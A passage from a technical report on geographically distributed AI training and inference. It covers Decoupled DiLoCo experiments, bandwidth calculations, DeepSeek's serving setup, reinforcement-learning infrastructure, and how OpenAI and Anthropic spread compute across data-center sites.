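| 8 learners | None | 100% | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| 8 learners | As with 1.2 million chips | 88% | 69.8 | 58.6 |

The differences are small and show no pattern. The result was similar for a mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.8 billion parameters per token. When trained with eight learners and failures, the model scored 68.4 on text and 54.3 on images, compared with 68.4 and 54.9 when trained synchronously without failures.

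Google also compared eight learners with synchronous training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, using fewer tokens. Text scores differed by less than a point, so Google's finding that the two methods matched at every size holds for text. But the average image score was lower with eight learners at all three sizes, by 0.6, 2.1 and 0.9 points, and the 9-billion-parameter model did worse on six of the seven image tests.

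Longer training may close this gap. When Google trained the smallest model on 1.3 trillion tokens instead of 26 billion, training with eight learners scored 52.1 on images, compared with 50.6 for synchronous training.

Google also gave three of the 5-billion-parameter models the same brief post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The two models from decoupled training scored about 3 points lower than the synchronous one on a knowledge test, but 5 and 12 points higher on a mathematics test. Differences this large in both directions could easily hide a small loss of quality.

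The grace window was essential when learners ran at different speeds. Google combined two types of TPU, which made the slowest learners 18% slower than the fastest, and added further random variation. Waiting for all eight learners reduced goodput to 84%. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput was 100%, but the average image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window raised the score to 37.0 without reducing goodput.

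### Bandwidth and the test across four regions

Infrequent exchanges also make slow links usable. Google calculated the bandwidth that eight data centers would need to train a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps while spending 95% of the time computing. Synchronous training would need 198 gigabits per second, while Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3, or 0.84 if it compressed each number in the outer gradient from 16 bits to 4.

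The total saving is a factor of about 236. Sending one of 24 fragments per step accounts for a factor of 24, and compression for a factor of four. The remaining factor of about 2.5 presumably comes from allowing more time for each transfer. Compression to 4 bits raised a small model's loss by only 0.09%, but compression to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

With the same approach, Epoch AI's 23-site design would need far less fiber. Each site would send 48 terabits per step instead of more than a petabit. Over a 4.75-second step, that requires 10 to 20 terabits per second even without compression, depending on how the synchronizer combines the data. One pair of fibers could carry that, whereas the synchronous design needs about 120 pairs. But the run would have 23 learners, more than Google has tested.

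Google tried the method over real distances with a 12-billion-parameter model. It placed eight learners in four US regions, connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, a speed Douillard says existing connections between data centers can provide. Training ran about as fast as with all learners in one data center. Synchronous training over the same links took more than ten times as long.

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large synchronous run would reserve more bandwidth. Nvidia did so and lost only about 4% of its training speed over 1,000 km. The test therefore shows that Decoupled DiLoCo can use links with too little bandwidth for synchronous training, but it doesn't show that distance rules out synchronous training. The published results for this run cover its speed but not the model's quality.

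The method also makes it easier to use spare chips. In another experiment, four learners trained throughout and up to 12 more joined for part of the time. With all 12, training took 62% as long as with the original four. Synchronous training with the same extra chips took 80% as long. When fewer chips joined, synchronous training was slower than without them, because adding them took more time than they saved.

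### What could go wrong at frontier scale

#### Quality may fall as learners multiply

Google used 16 learners for its highest simulated goodput, but only eight for the larger quality experiments. The only models it trained with 16 learners from start to finish had 2 billion parameters and were trained on 26 billion tokens. With failures as frequent as in a cluster of 2.4 million chips, the text score was 53.4 with 16 learners and 54.6 with eight, and the image score was 34.3 with 16 and 37.3 with eight. Google expects larger models and more data to reduce the drop in scores.

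Combining the learners' updates is part of the difficulty. Google found that the updates point in nearly perpendicular directions. The average of *M* perpendicular updates of length *R* has a length of only *R*/√*M*, so with 16 learners the shared model moves only about a quarter as far as each learner did. Google therefore averages the lengths and directions separately, which raised the image score from 28.2 to 33.6 with 16 learners and no failures.

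*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured how the original DiLoCo, with an exchange every 30 steps, affects loss at different model sizes. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with synchronous training on the same amount of data.

| Parameters | 2 learners | 4 learners | 8 learners |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
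| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.18% | +0.18% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | +0.29% | Not tested |

Up to 2.4 billion parameters, the disadvantage shrinks steadily as the model grows. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to these results for each number of learners, with *N* as the number of parameters:

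Synchronous loss = 18.129 × *N*^−0.0953

Loss with four learners = 19.762 × *N*^−0.0992

The formulas predict that, as models grow, loss falls faster with four learners than with synchronous training. The two predicted losses are equal at about 4 billion parameters, and above that size four learners should do better. At 10 billion parameters, the formulas predict a loss about 0.4% lower with four learners than with synchronous training, but the measured loss was 0.29% higher.

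One possible reason is that Charles and colleagues tuned the training settings only for the smaller models and used predicted settings for the two largest. Still, the largest runs don't show that the penalty for using more than two learners disappears as models grow.

The comparison with synchronous training also understates how much splitting the work raises the loss, because the outer optimizer improves training even with a single learner. At 2.4 billion parameters, one learner had a loss 0.4% below that of synchronous training. Splitting the work among eight learners therefore raised the loss by about 1.5%, rather than the 1.1% measured against synchronous training.

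Small differences in loss can correspond to large amounts of computation. Using these data, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one learner to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so a run needs 1.5 times as much. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run with 16 learners needs about 1.7 times as much.

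With such a penalty, decoupling would be worthwhile only if failures were very frequent. In Google's simulation with 2.4 million chips, the penalty would reduce decoupled training's 86% goodput to an effective 50%, still more than the 40% of elastic synchronous training. At the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU run, it would reduce 98% goodput to an effective 57%, far less than the 80% or more that the synchronous system would reach. Decoupling would break even there only if 16 learners needed no more than about 1.2 times as much computation.

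The true penalty may be that small, but nobody has measured it for a frontier model. Epoch AI's estimate comes from small models and the original DiLoCo, and Google's newer version showed almost no loss with eight learners in its longest run.

Other groups have had mixed results with DiLoCo. *OpenDiLoCo*, an open-source replication from 2024, trained a model across four countries on two continents, but concluded that the method is effective only in specific scenarios. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) tried a version of the method on a small open-source model. According to the Decoupled DiLoCo Team, the model turned out worse than with ordinary training. The team argues that post-training can't make up for such a loss, so the method has to match synchronous training from the start.

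#### Old updates

A learner may compute its update from a version of the model that has since changed. In *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay*, Shah and Sun (2026) tested the effect by deliberately delaying updates. With a one-billion-parameter model and a delay of eight rounds, DiLoCo's standard outer optimizer failed, and the loss rose to 241, compared with about 10.8 for random guessing. Their own optimizer, which gives older updates less weight, kept the loss below the random-guessing level.

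This is weak evidence against Decoupled DiLoCo. The runs were so short that even without delay the loss was about 7.5, whereas Charles and colleagues reached about 2.5 with a model of similar size. The delays were also much longer than Google's. A delay of eight rounds, at eight steps each, is 64 steps, while Google's exchanges take two steps and a recovering learner may be at most 24 steps behind. Shah and Sun also describe the 2.4 million chips, which were simulated, as a real cluster.

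Still, training must suffer beyond some delay, and nobody knows how long that delay is for a very large model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a more cautious method, in which learners do part of each exchange in the background, then stop for a second part that brings their weights closer together when training would otherwise become unstable.

#### Each learner is still a large system

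With 2.4 million chips and 16 learners, each learner has 150,000 chips, one and a half times as many as in Meta's full-scale test. Training within each learner is synchronous, so failures and data movement limit a learner's size as they would any other system's.

A company could use more and smaller learners, but each must hold the complete model, as Meta's replicas must, and quality may suffer as the number of learners grows.

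Power is easier to find for 16 learners than for one huge system. If the chips were GB200s, a learner with 150,000 of them would need about 300 MW of IT power, which several existing sites exceed. Sixteen such learners would need 4.8 GW in total, far more than any single site has today.

Using several learners also eases the data-movement limit, because it allows larger batches. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch size grows in proportion to the number of learners raised to the power of 0.34, so it is about twice as large with eight learners as with one.

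### Training over the public internet

Small companies use methods like DiLoCo to train models on computers owned by many different people. Home internet connections usually upload about 60 megabits per second. With ordinary data parallelism, one exchange for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days over such a connection. Training the model took about 235,000 steps, so Epoch AI estimates that the full run would have taken 5,000 years this way.

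DiLoCo makes smaller runs practical. Prime Intellect, one of these companies, trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The participating computers trained for 100 steps at a time, which took about 38 minutes, and then spent 7 minutes exchanging data compressed to 8 bits. Streaming could hide most of that delay, and stronger compression would allow larger models.

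But every participant in a DiLoCo run has to hold the whole model, which excludes most home computers once the model is large. Pluralis Research avoids this by splitting the model's layers among participants. It compresses the activations sent between participants by up to 100-fold, and has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

Reinforcement learning is better suited to training over the internet. Most of the work is generating attempts at a problem, which participants can do independently with a version of the model that is a few steps old. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes for INTELLECT-2, the largest such run that Epoch AI knew of.

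#### Can it catch up?

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest internet-based training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. At the end of 2025, the largest internet-based runs still used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier runs. Epoch AI calculated that internet-based training would catch up in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031, if both trends held.

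Epoch AI thinks bandwidth probably won't prevent this. But by the same rule as before, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computation as a central system to produce an equally good model.

Finding enough computers is harder. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, simulated proteins on its members' machines. At its peak, it could have performed 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about as many as it took to train GPT-4. Bitcoin shows what people may contribute when they are paid. Its network has cost about $30 billion. That much money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI computing, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, though Colossus 2 could do more than that in three months.

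From these two examples, Epoch AI estimates that internet-based runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that their rapid growth could continue for three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, they would reach even 5,000-fold growth in less than three years. Frontier runs would grow about 100-fold in that time if their trend continued, so the internet-based runs would still be about 20 times smaller.

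Epoch AI therefore considers it unlikely that these networks will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. Frontier companies have little reason to join them, because they can afford more efficient data centers of their own. Many proposals for regulating AI rely on compute staying concentrated in a few large sites, which a government can monitor much more easily than thousands of small ones.

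## DeepSeek's serving system: how large an inference system needs to be

An inference service needs even less communication between sites than DiLoCo, because one replica can answer a request without results from the others. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of its service. Over 24 hours in late February 2025, it ran its V3 and R1 models on at most 278 servers, each with eight H800 GPUs (a version of the H100 with slower links, made for China). Of these 2,224 GPUs, no more than 144 had to work in step.

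DeepSeek serves its newer models in much the same way. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that model's inference software "largely inherits" from V3's. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the same arrangement with additional GPUs for processing images. Neither paper gives the number of GPUs in each group, so the 2025 account is still the better guide to size.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

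A model answers a request in two phases. In *prefill*, it processes all the tokens in the prompt together. In *decode*, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Both phases add to the *KV cache*, which stores intermediate results so that the model can refer back to earlier tokens without processing them again.

Prefill keeps a GPU's arithmetic units busy, while decode spends much of its time reading from memory. If the same GPUs did both, a long prompt could delay other users' answers. DeepSeek therefore uses separate groups of GPUs for the two phases. Each group holds a complete copy of the model, with the experts spread over all the GPUs in the group. A prefill group passes the finished KV cache to a decode group.

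The table uses DeepSeek's figures as reproduced in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. The last two rows come from dividing the day's tokens by the speed of each server.

| | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Servers per group | 4 | 18 |
| GPUs per group | 32 | 144 |
| Tokens in 24 hours | 608 billion | 168 billion |
| Tokens per second per server | 73,700 | 14,800 |
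| Average number of servers | 95 | 131 |
| Average number of groups | 24 | 7 |

The two server counts add up to about 227, the average DeepSeek reported. So on average, about seven decode replicas generated all the answers.

### What determines the size of a replica

A replica needs enough memory for the whole model. V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least nine GPUs. Each token uses only 37 billion of the parameters, but this doesn't reduce the memory needed. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that the model chooses experts anew in every layer for every token, so all of them have to be in memory.

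DeepSeek uses 144 GPUs rather than nine because a larger group can serve more people per GPU. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper for Epoch AI, shows why with a simple calculation. Suppose that a GPU works on *b* answers at once. To add one token to each of them, it has to read its weights from memory once and do the arithmetic for all *b* answers. With *P* parameters of *q* bytes each, the two tasks take

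*qP*/*R* and 2*bP*/*C*

seconds, where *R* is the number of bytes the GPU can read per second and *C* the number of operations it can perform per second. The tasks overlap, so the slower one sets the pace. They take equally long when

*b* = *qC*/(2*R*)

For an H100 with 8-bit numbers, that is about 300 answers. With fewer, the arithmetic units spend time waiting for memory, so the GPU could serve more people without slowing down any answers, but adding more beyond that point slows them all.

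A mixture-of-experts model needs a much larger batch. In V3, each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so an expert processes one token in 32 on average. For each expert to receive about 300 tokens at a time, the group has to work on about 9,700 answers at once. DeepSeek's decode groups each worked on more than that, roughly 12,700, since each group produced about 266,000 tokens per second and a typical user received 20 to 22.

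Each of the 12,700 conversations needs memory for its KV cache. Erdil puts V3's cache at about 60 kilobytes per token. At 5,000 tokens per conversation, the caches would fill 3.8 terabytes, a third of the group's memory. At 100,000 tokens, they would need 76 terabytes, more than six times what the group has, and the operator would have to serve fewer conversations at once or add GPUs.

A more compact cache removes much of this problem. V4.1-Flash stores only 890 bytes per token for the part of the cache that covers the whole conversation. The same 12,700 long conversations would take 1.1 terabytes, plus a small amount for the most recent tokens.

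A decode group doesn't have to be as large as DeepSeek's. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) runs V4.1-Flash on eight GPUs, allows conversations of about a million tokens and moves part of the cache to CPU memory. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per server for a system of 96 H100s, 50% more than DeepSeek achieved. But that test used 2,000-token prompts, while DeepSeek was serving real user requests.

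Large groups also make it hard to add capacity in small steps. *ExpertPlex* (2026) points out that operators can add capacity only in whole replicas and must keep prefill and decode in the right proportion. One reported setup for V3 combines 32 prefill GPUs with 320 decode GPUs. A company that needs slightly more capacity than this provides has to add hundreds of GPUs or rearrange the ones it has.

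### Why more GPUs stop making answers faster

Splitting a model across more GPUs shortens the time each one spends reading weights. But the GPUs have to combine their results several times in every layer, and these exchanges take longer as the number of GPUs grows. Beyond some size, the added delay outweighs the time saved.

Erdil works this out for Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model without experts. It has 80 layers with four matrix multiplications in sequence, so each token requires 320 exchanges. If *n* GPUs divide each matrix by both rows and columns, only about √*n* of them take part in any one sum. With a ring and a delay of one microsecond between neighbors, an exchange takes 2(√*n* − 1) microseconds. A single GPU would need 42.8 milliseconds to read all the weights at 16 bits per parameter. The time per token in milliseconds is therefore

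0.64(√*n* − 1) + 42.8/*n*

| GPUs | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanges (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 21.4 | 0.3 | 46 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 153 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 234 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 194 |
| 256 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 102 |
| 1,024 | 0.04 | 19.8 | 50 |

The speed peaks at 26 GPUs. With 1,024, the model would generate text only slightly faster than with two. The formula exaggerates this decline, because engineers would use a tree instead of a ring for so many GPUs. But even by Erdil's more precise estimate for trees, 1,024 GPUs would spend about 14 milliseconds per token on exchanges, more than three times the total time per token with 26 GPUs.

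In general, the fastest replica has

*n* = (*T*/*D*)^(2/3)

A model runs fastest on (*T*/*D*)^(2/3) GPUs, where *T* is the time one GPU would need to read all the weights and *D* is the delay between neighboring GPUs multiplied by the number of exchanges. For Llama 3 70B, that is (42.8/0.32)^(2/3), or 26. A model with eight times as many parameters in the same number of layers would run fastest on four times as many GPUs, at about half the speed of the smaller model.

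Larger models usually have more layers too, which slows them further. For Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, Erdil calculates a maximum of 86 tokens per second on 79 GPUs. As a rule of thumb, the maximum speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters. This fits Google's measurements well, in which the fastest times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

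The latency wall in training has the same cause, but each training step processes millions of tokens, so a run reaches the wall only at a very large size. In decode, each answer gains only one token per pass through the model, so the delays already matter with a few dozen GPUs.

Erdil's fuller calculation for DeepSeek-V3 includes the time needed to start each operation. In this calculation, the model reaches its maximum speed of 215 tokens per second with only 14 GPUs, but they can work on only one answer at a time. A compromise between speed and cost uses 54 GPUs to generate 247 answers at once, each at 116 tokens per second. DeepSeek's 144 GPUs generated 50 times as many answers at once, at less than a fifth of that speed. DeepSeek made its replicas large to lower the cost per answer.

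#### Several tokens per pass

Both of these speeds for V3 assume *speculative decoding*, which partly avoids the delay. A small model proposes the next several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. The answers have the same probabilities as if the large model had worked alone. Erdil estimates that speculative decoding can halve the time per token.

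*DSpark* (2026), a DeepSeek paper on such a method, tested it with an 8-billion-parameter model. Each pass yielded an average of 6.2 tokens on school mathematics but 3.2 on a set of difficult chat questions, whose answers are harder to predict. Checking proposals that the model then rejects wastes computing power, so DSpark checks fewer proposals when the servers are busy.

#### Why a replica stays in one place

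Distance would delay every exchange. V4-Pro, the largest V4 model, has 61 layers, and expert parallelism requires two exchanges in each. If half the experts were at a second site 100 km away, each exchange would take at least half a millisecond longer. The 122 exchanges would add 61 milliseconds per token, limiting each response to about 16 tokens per second without speculative decoding. At 1,000 km, the limit would be below two tokens per second.

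Bandwidth is another reason to keep GPUs close together. DeepSeek calculates that V4-Pro's expert exchanges can finish while the GPU computes if it has one gigabyte per second of link bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion operations per second it performs. An H100 at its 8-bit peak would therefore need about 325 gigabytes per second. NVLink provides 450, while a typical network connection between servers provides 50. GPUs run far below their peak during decode, so the slower links may be enough, but the difference in bandwidth explains the appeal of Nvidia's 72-GPU NVLink racks. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia and the open-source project vLLM quickly provided a setup for running V4-Pro on these racks.

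### Growing by adding replicas

A company that needs more capacity can add replicas rather than enlarge them, using software to assign each request to a replica with room for it. According to Atlas Cloud, DeepSeek used this flexibility daily by moving servers from the service to research and training at night, when demand was low.

Failures also do less damage than in a synchronous training run. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) cites 8.8 failures a week in an inference cluster of 4,000 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, DeepSeek's service would have about four failures a week, and each decode group would fail about once every three weeks.

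One failure can still stop a whole group, because its GPUs wait for each other in every layer. With seven decode groups, DeepSeek would lose a seventh of its writing capacity until it replaced the broken part or rearranged the group. The loss would hardly be noticeable if it had 700 groups. Uneven work can also hold up a whole group, so *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's paper on a mixture-of-experts model, recommends sending each new request to the least busy GPU and keeping extra copies of popular experts.

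#### What still limits the service

The number of chips and the power to run them limit any service, but the operator has much more choice about where to put the chips. If each server needs 10 kilowatts, a decode group needs 180 kilowatts, which a small data center can supply. At the same power per server, a service 100 times as large as DeepSeek's would need about 227 megawatts for its servers, which could be at one site or spread across dozens.

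Better software reduces the number of chips a service needs. vLLM reports that it increased the output of each H200 GPU from about 1,500 to 2,200 tokens per second when running DeepSeek models. An operator could then handle the same demand with about a third fewer replicas.

Distance to the user matters less than distance within a replica. A network round trip between the user and the model often takes about 100 milliseconds, according to Erdil, but the user waits for it only once per request. An answer of 500 tokens takes 24 seconds at DeepSeek's speed, so this delay makes little difference. It matters more when a program on the user's computer works with the model in many short exchanges, since 200 exchanges add 20 seconds of delay.

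Replicas are also not completely independent when a conversation continues. The next request contains everything said so far, and the service doesn't have to process that text again if it still has the KV cache for it. In DeepSeek's service, 56.3% of the input tokens were already cached. Without the cache, the prefill groups would have processed 2.3 times as many tokens.

DeepSeek therefore keeps the caches in shared storage that any of its servers can read. DeepSeek's *open infra index* gives a peak read speed of more than 40 gibibytes per second per server, so a server can load the six-gigabyte cache of a 100,000-token V3 conversation in about 0.14 seconds. Sending the cache to another site over a 10-gigabit link would take nearly five seconds. Judging by its average speed, one server could process the conversation again in about three seconds, so moving the cache would save little. It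 would be better to send the user's next request to the site that already has the cache.

This constraint has weakened. The equivalent cache for V4.1-Flash is about 89 megabytes, which the same link could carry in 0.07 seconds. DeepSeek now keeps these caches for at least 72 hours.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, receives scores for its attempts and learns to repeat what worked. Independent machines can generate the attempts, as in Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, but the GPUs that update the weights form a coupled system called the trainer. According to Chen and colleagues, generating attempts takes about 80% of training time on reasoning problems and about half when the model learns to use tools.

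Suppose a company uses 500,000 GPUs for reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and divides them in proportion to these times. The trainer would then have 100,000 GPUs, about as many as Meta's full-scale test used. The other 400,000 could be spread across many sites.

#### Keeping failures apart

Chen and colleagues built RobustRL to take advantage of this division. If a machine that generates attempts fails, RobustRL replaces only that machine. If part of the trainer fails, the whole trainer has to restart, but the machines generating attempts keep working. Some of them can also replace the broken trainer machines, so the company doesn't have to keep spares idle.

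In a test on 256 GPUs with an 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers deliberately caused frequent failures in the trainer. RobustRL kept effective training time above 80%, compared with 60% for an earlier system that restarted everything, and training finished 8% to 17% sooner. Both the model and the system were small, so the test is better evidence for the principle than for the size of the gain on a frontier model.

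The trainer is the part that most needs protection. Chen and colleagues cite 30 interruptions a week per 1,000 GPUs for training, compared with 2.2 for inference. The training rate looks high, because it would mean an interruption every 3.4 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, while even Meta's pessimistic estimate is one every 18 minutes. The two rates also come from different clusters and may be based on different definitions of failure.

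#### Sending out new weights

After an update, the trainer has to send the new weights to the machines that generate attempts. For a model the size of V3, the weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. If the trainer sends them to another site every ten minutes, the link has to carry about 9 gigabits per second. The site needs to receive only one copy, because its machines can pass the weights on to each other, as they do in RobustRL.

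Training the same model synchronously across two sites, with five-second steps and 16-bit gradients, would need a link that carries more than 2 terabits per second, about 240 times as much. The attempts add little traffic in the other direction, since a million tokens per second at four bytes each is 32 megabits per second.

Ten minutes between updates is plausible, since Chen and colleagues note that one step of reinforcement learning can last minutes or hours. Halving the length of a step would double the required bandwidth.

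#### The cost of stale attempts

Some attempts take much longer than others. If the trainer waits for the slowest, most of the machines sit idle. If it continues without them, the unfinished attempts will come partly from an outdated model. At 21 tokens per second, an attempt of 30,000 tokens takes 24 minutes. If the model is updated every ten minutes, the start of that attempt will have come from a model two versions old by the time the attempt finishes.

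DeepSeek accepts this for nearly all its reinforcement learning. In training V4.1-Flash, it paused unfinished attempts whenever enough others had finished, updated the model on the same GPUs, and then had the new version continue the paused attempts. Generation and updating can therefore alternate on one set of machines or run on separate ones.

Stale attempts waste some computation and can make training unstable. When DeepSeek started several extra batches of attempts in advance, its training measurements began to oscillate severely. It now starts new attempts a few at a time as others finish, limits how much of the training data may come from older versions of the model, and ignores tokens that are too old. Short attempts finish first and would otherwise dominate early training, so DeepSeek can throw some of them away.

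Neither DeepSeek nor Chen and colleagues measured how much staleness harms the finished model. Chen and colleagues call the loss acceptable, and DeepSeek's wide use of the method suggests it agrees, at least for the delays within its own clusters. Sites with slow links would receive new weights later, and their attempts would be older when they reached the trainer.

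## How OpenAI and Anthropic spread their compute over many sites

Inference and most of the work in reinforcement learning don't need one large system, so a project can use far more chips than any single site holds, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's largest site held about 40% of the company's computing capacity, while the largest site that OpenAI had to itself held about 15% of OpenAI's. Both companies rent most of this hardware from cloud companies, and Anthropic also rents some from a competitor.

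### Which sites each company uses

Epoch AI marks some of its attributions as "likely" or "speculative". The first table shows the sites it links to OpenAI, with the latest capacities as of November 2026.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | OpenAI's use |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | Only listed user |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | Likely, shared with Microsoft |
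| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 369 | 446,000 | Likely, shared with Microsoft |
| Goodyear, Arizona | Microsoft | 202 | 205,000 | Likely, shared with Microsoft |
| Project Osmium, Iowa | Microsoft | 190 | 156,000 | Only listed user |
| CoreWeave Norway | CoreWeave | 42 | 51,000 | Speculative |
| CoreWeave Dalton, Georgia | CoreWeave | 28 | 32,000 | Speculative |

The Abilene figure is partly a guess. Oracle said on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* assumes that the other two started operating on November 1. OpenAI's share of the three joint campuses is unknown. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* describe those two campuses as likely training sites for OpenAI, but Microsoft has trained its own model at Goodyear, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*. Osmium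 is the oldest of the group. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Project Osmium*, one of its buildings reportedly held the roughly 25,000 A100s on which OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. The two small CoreWeave sites come from a copy of Epoch AI's data published by Globaia (2026).

Anthropic's list has more kinds of owner:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Anthropic's use |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
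| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | Only listed user |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 340 | 276,000 | Only listed user |
| Lake Mariner, New York | AI XPV Platform | 210 | 293,000 | Likely |
| Madison, Mississippi | Amazon | 284 | 214,000 | Speculative |
| Ridgeland | Amazon | about 225 | 170,000 | Listed without a rating |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | Shared with SpaceXAI and Cursor |

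New Carlisle belongs to Project Rainier, Amazon's program of data centers for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Madison is probably part of it too, though Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* treats Anthropic's presence there as speculative. Ridgeland's computing capacity comes from the table Epoch AI published in June, and its power figure assumes Madison's ratio of power to computing. Lake Mariner is a former coal plant that now holds Google's TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner*. Epoch AI raised its estimate for the site from 42 to 210 MW at the end of October.

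These lists are incomplete. In September 2026, the sites that Epoch AI tracked held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*. At the end of 2025, the sites in the first table had about 1.06 million H100-equivalents, only about 60% of OpenAI's estimated total even if OpenAI had used all of them. New Carlisle and Madison together also had a little under 60% of Anthropic's total. Both companies must therefore have had a lot of compute at sites that Epoch AI doesn't track or can't attribute, so their compute is more dispersed than the tables suggest.

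### The largest site compared with the total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each developer used at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned the hardware. The next table compares those totals with the largest sites at that time.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total (H100-equivalents) | 1,743,000 | 1,190,000 |
| 90% range for the total | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
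| Largest site with no other listed user | Abilene, 255,000 | New Carlisle, 471,000 |
| Share of total | 15% | 40% |
| Largest shared site | Fairwater Atlanta, 388,000 | None known |
| Share of total, if used alone | 22% | – |

Anthropic's percentage is especially uncertain because the main evidence for its total capacity is a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its own capacity as 1.9 GW. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, which would suggest a bigger gap in capacity than the memo does. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. Across Epoch AI's range for Anthropic's total capacity, New Carlisle's share could be from 27% to 56%.

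The sites and the companies' totals have both grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites some outside forecasts that each company will have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. New Carlisle would then have 17% to 21% of Anthropic's power, and Abilene 14% to 16% of OpenAI's. Anthropic would have become less dependent on New Carlisle even though the site grew by two thirds in the year. According to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI predicted in its memo that Anthropic would have only 3 to 4 GW, which would put New Carlisle's share at 26% to 35%.

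SpaceXAI instead concentrated its compute in Memphis, where Colossus 1 and 2 had about 550,000 of the 615,000 H100-equivalents it used at the end of 2025, or about 90%. But SpaceXAI also had the least compute of the five developers Epoch AI compared. Even now, Colossus 2 has only about 8% of the 15.7 GW of IT power at the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks.

### Why they use so many sites

The tables can't show that a technical limit forced either company to spread out, and OpenAI's choices at Abilene suggest that no such limit applied there. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at the site. Epoch AI also lists an Abilene expansion for Microsoft that should reach 1.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2027, so the site could evidently take more chips.

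Some of OpenAI's apparent dispersion comes from how a site is defined. Its Shackelford campus, 20 km from Abilene, is due to have 1,400 MW and 3.6 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. Epoch AI counts it as a second site because its rule of thumb for a single site is 10 km. The distance hardly matters for a training run, since light covers it in a tenth of a millisecond. With enough fiber between them, the two campuses could host a run larger than the 2.5 million GPUs in the data-movement calculation.

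#### Power

Power is the most clearly stated reason for using many sites. Microsoft told SiliconANGLE (2025) that it had distributed the Fairwater network over several regions to get enough electricity. This explanation comes from Microsoft rather than OpenAI, but OpenAI is one of the network's main customers.

OpenAI's plans would need several sites in any case. Stargate, its building program with partners such as Oracle, aims for 10 GW at a cost of $500 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate*. No site under construction comes close to that capacity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "there's so much infrastructure that's required" when he presented five new Stargate sites, as quoted in Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. He was explaining the total amount of infrastructure rather than the number of sites, but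 a total this large more or less implies several sites.

Using several sites also reduces the damage if one project fails. OpenAI has a Stargate site in Lordstown, Ohio, which has banned future data centers, and residents oppose its site in Michigan.

#### Landlords and chips

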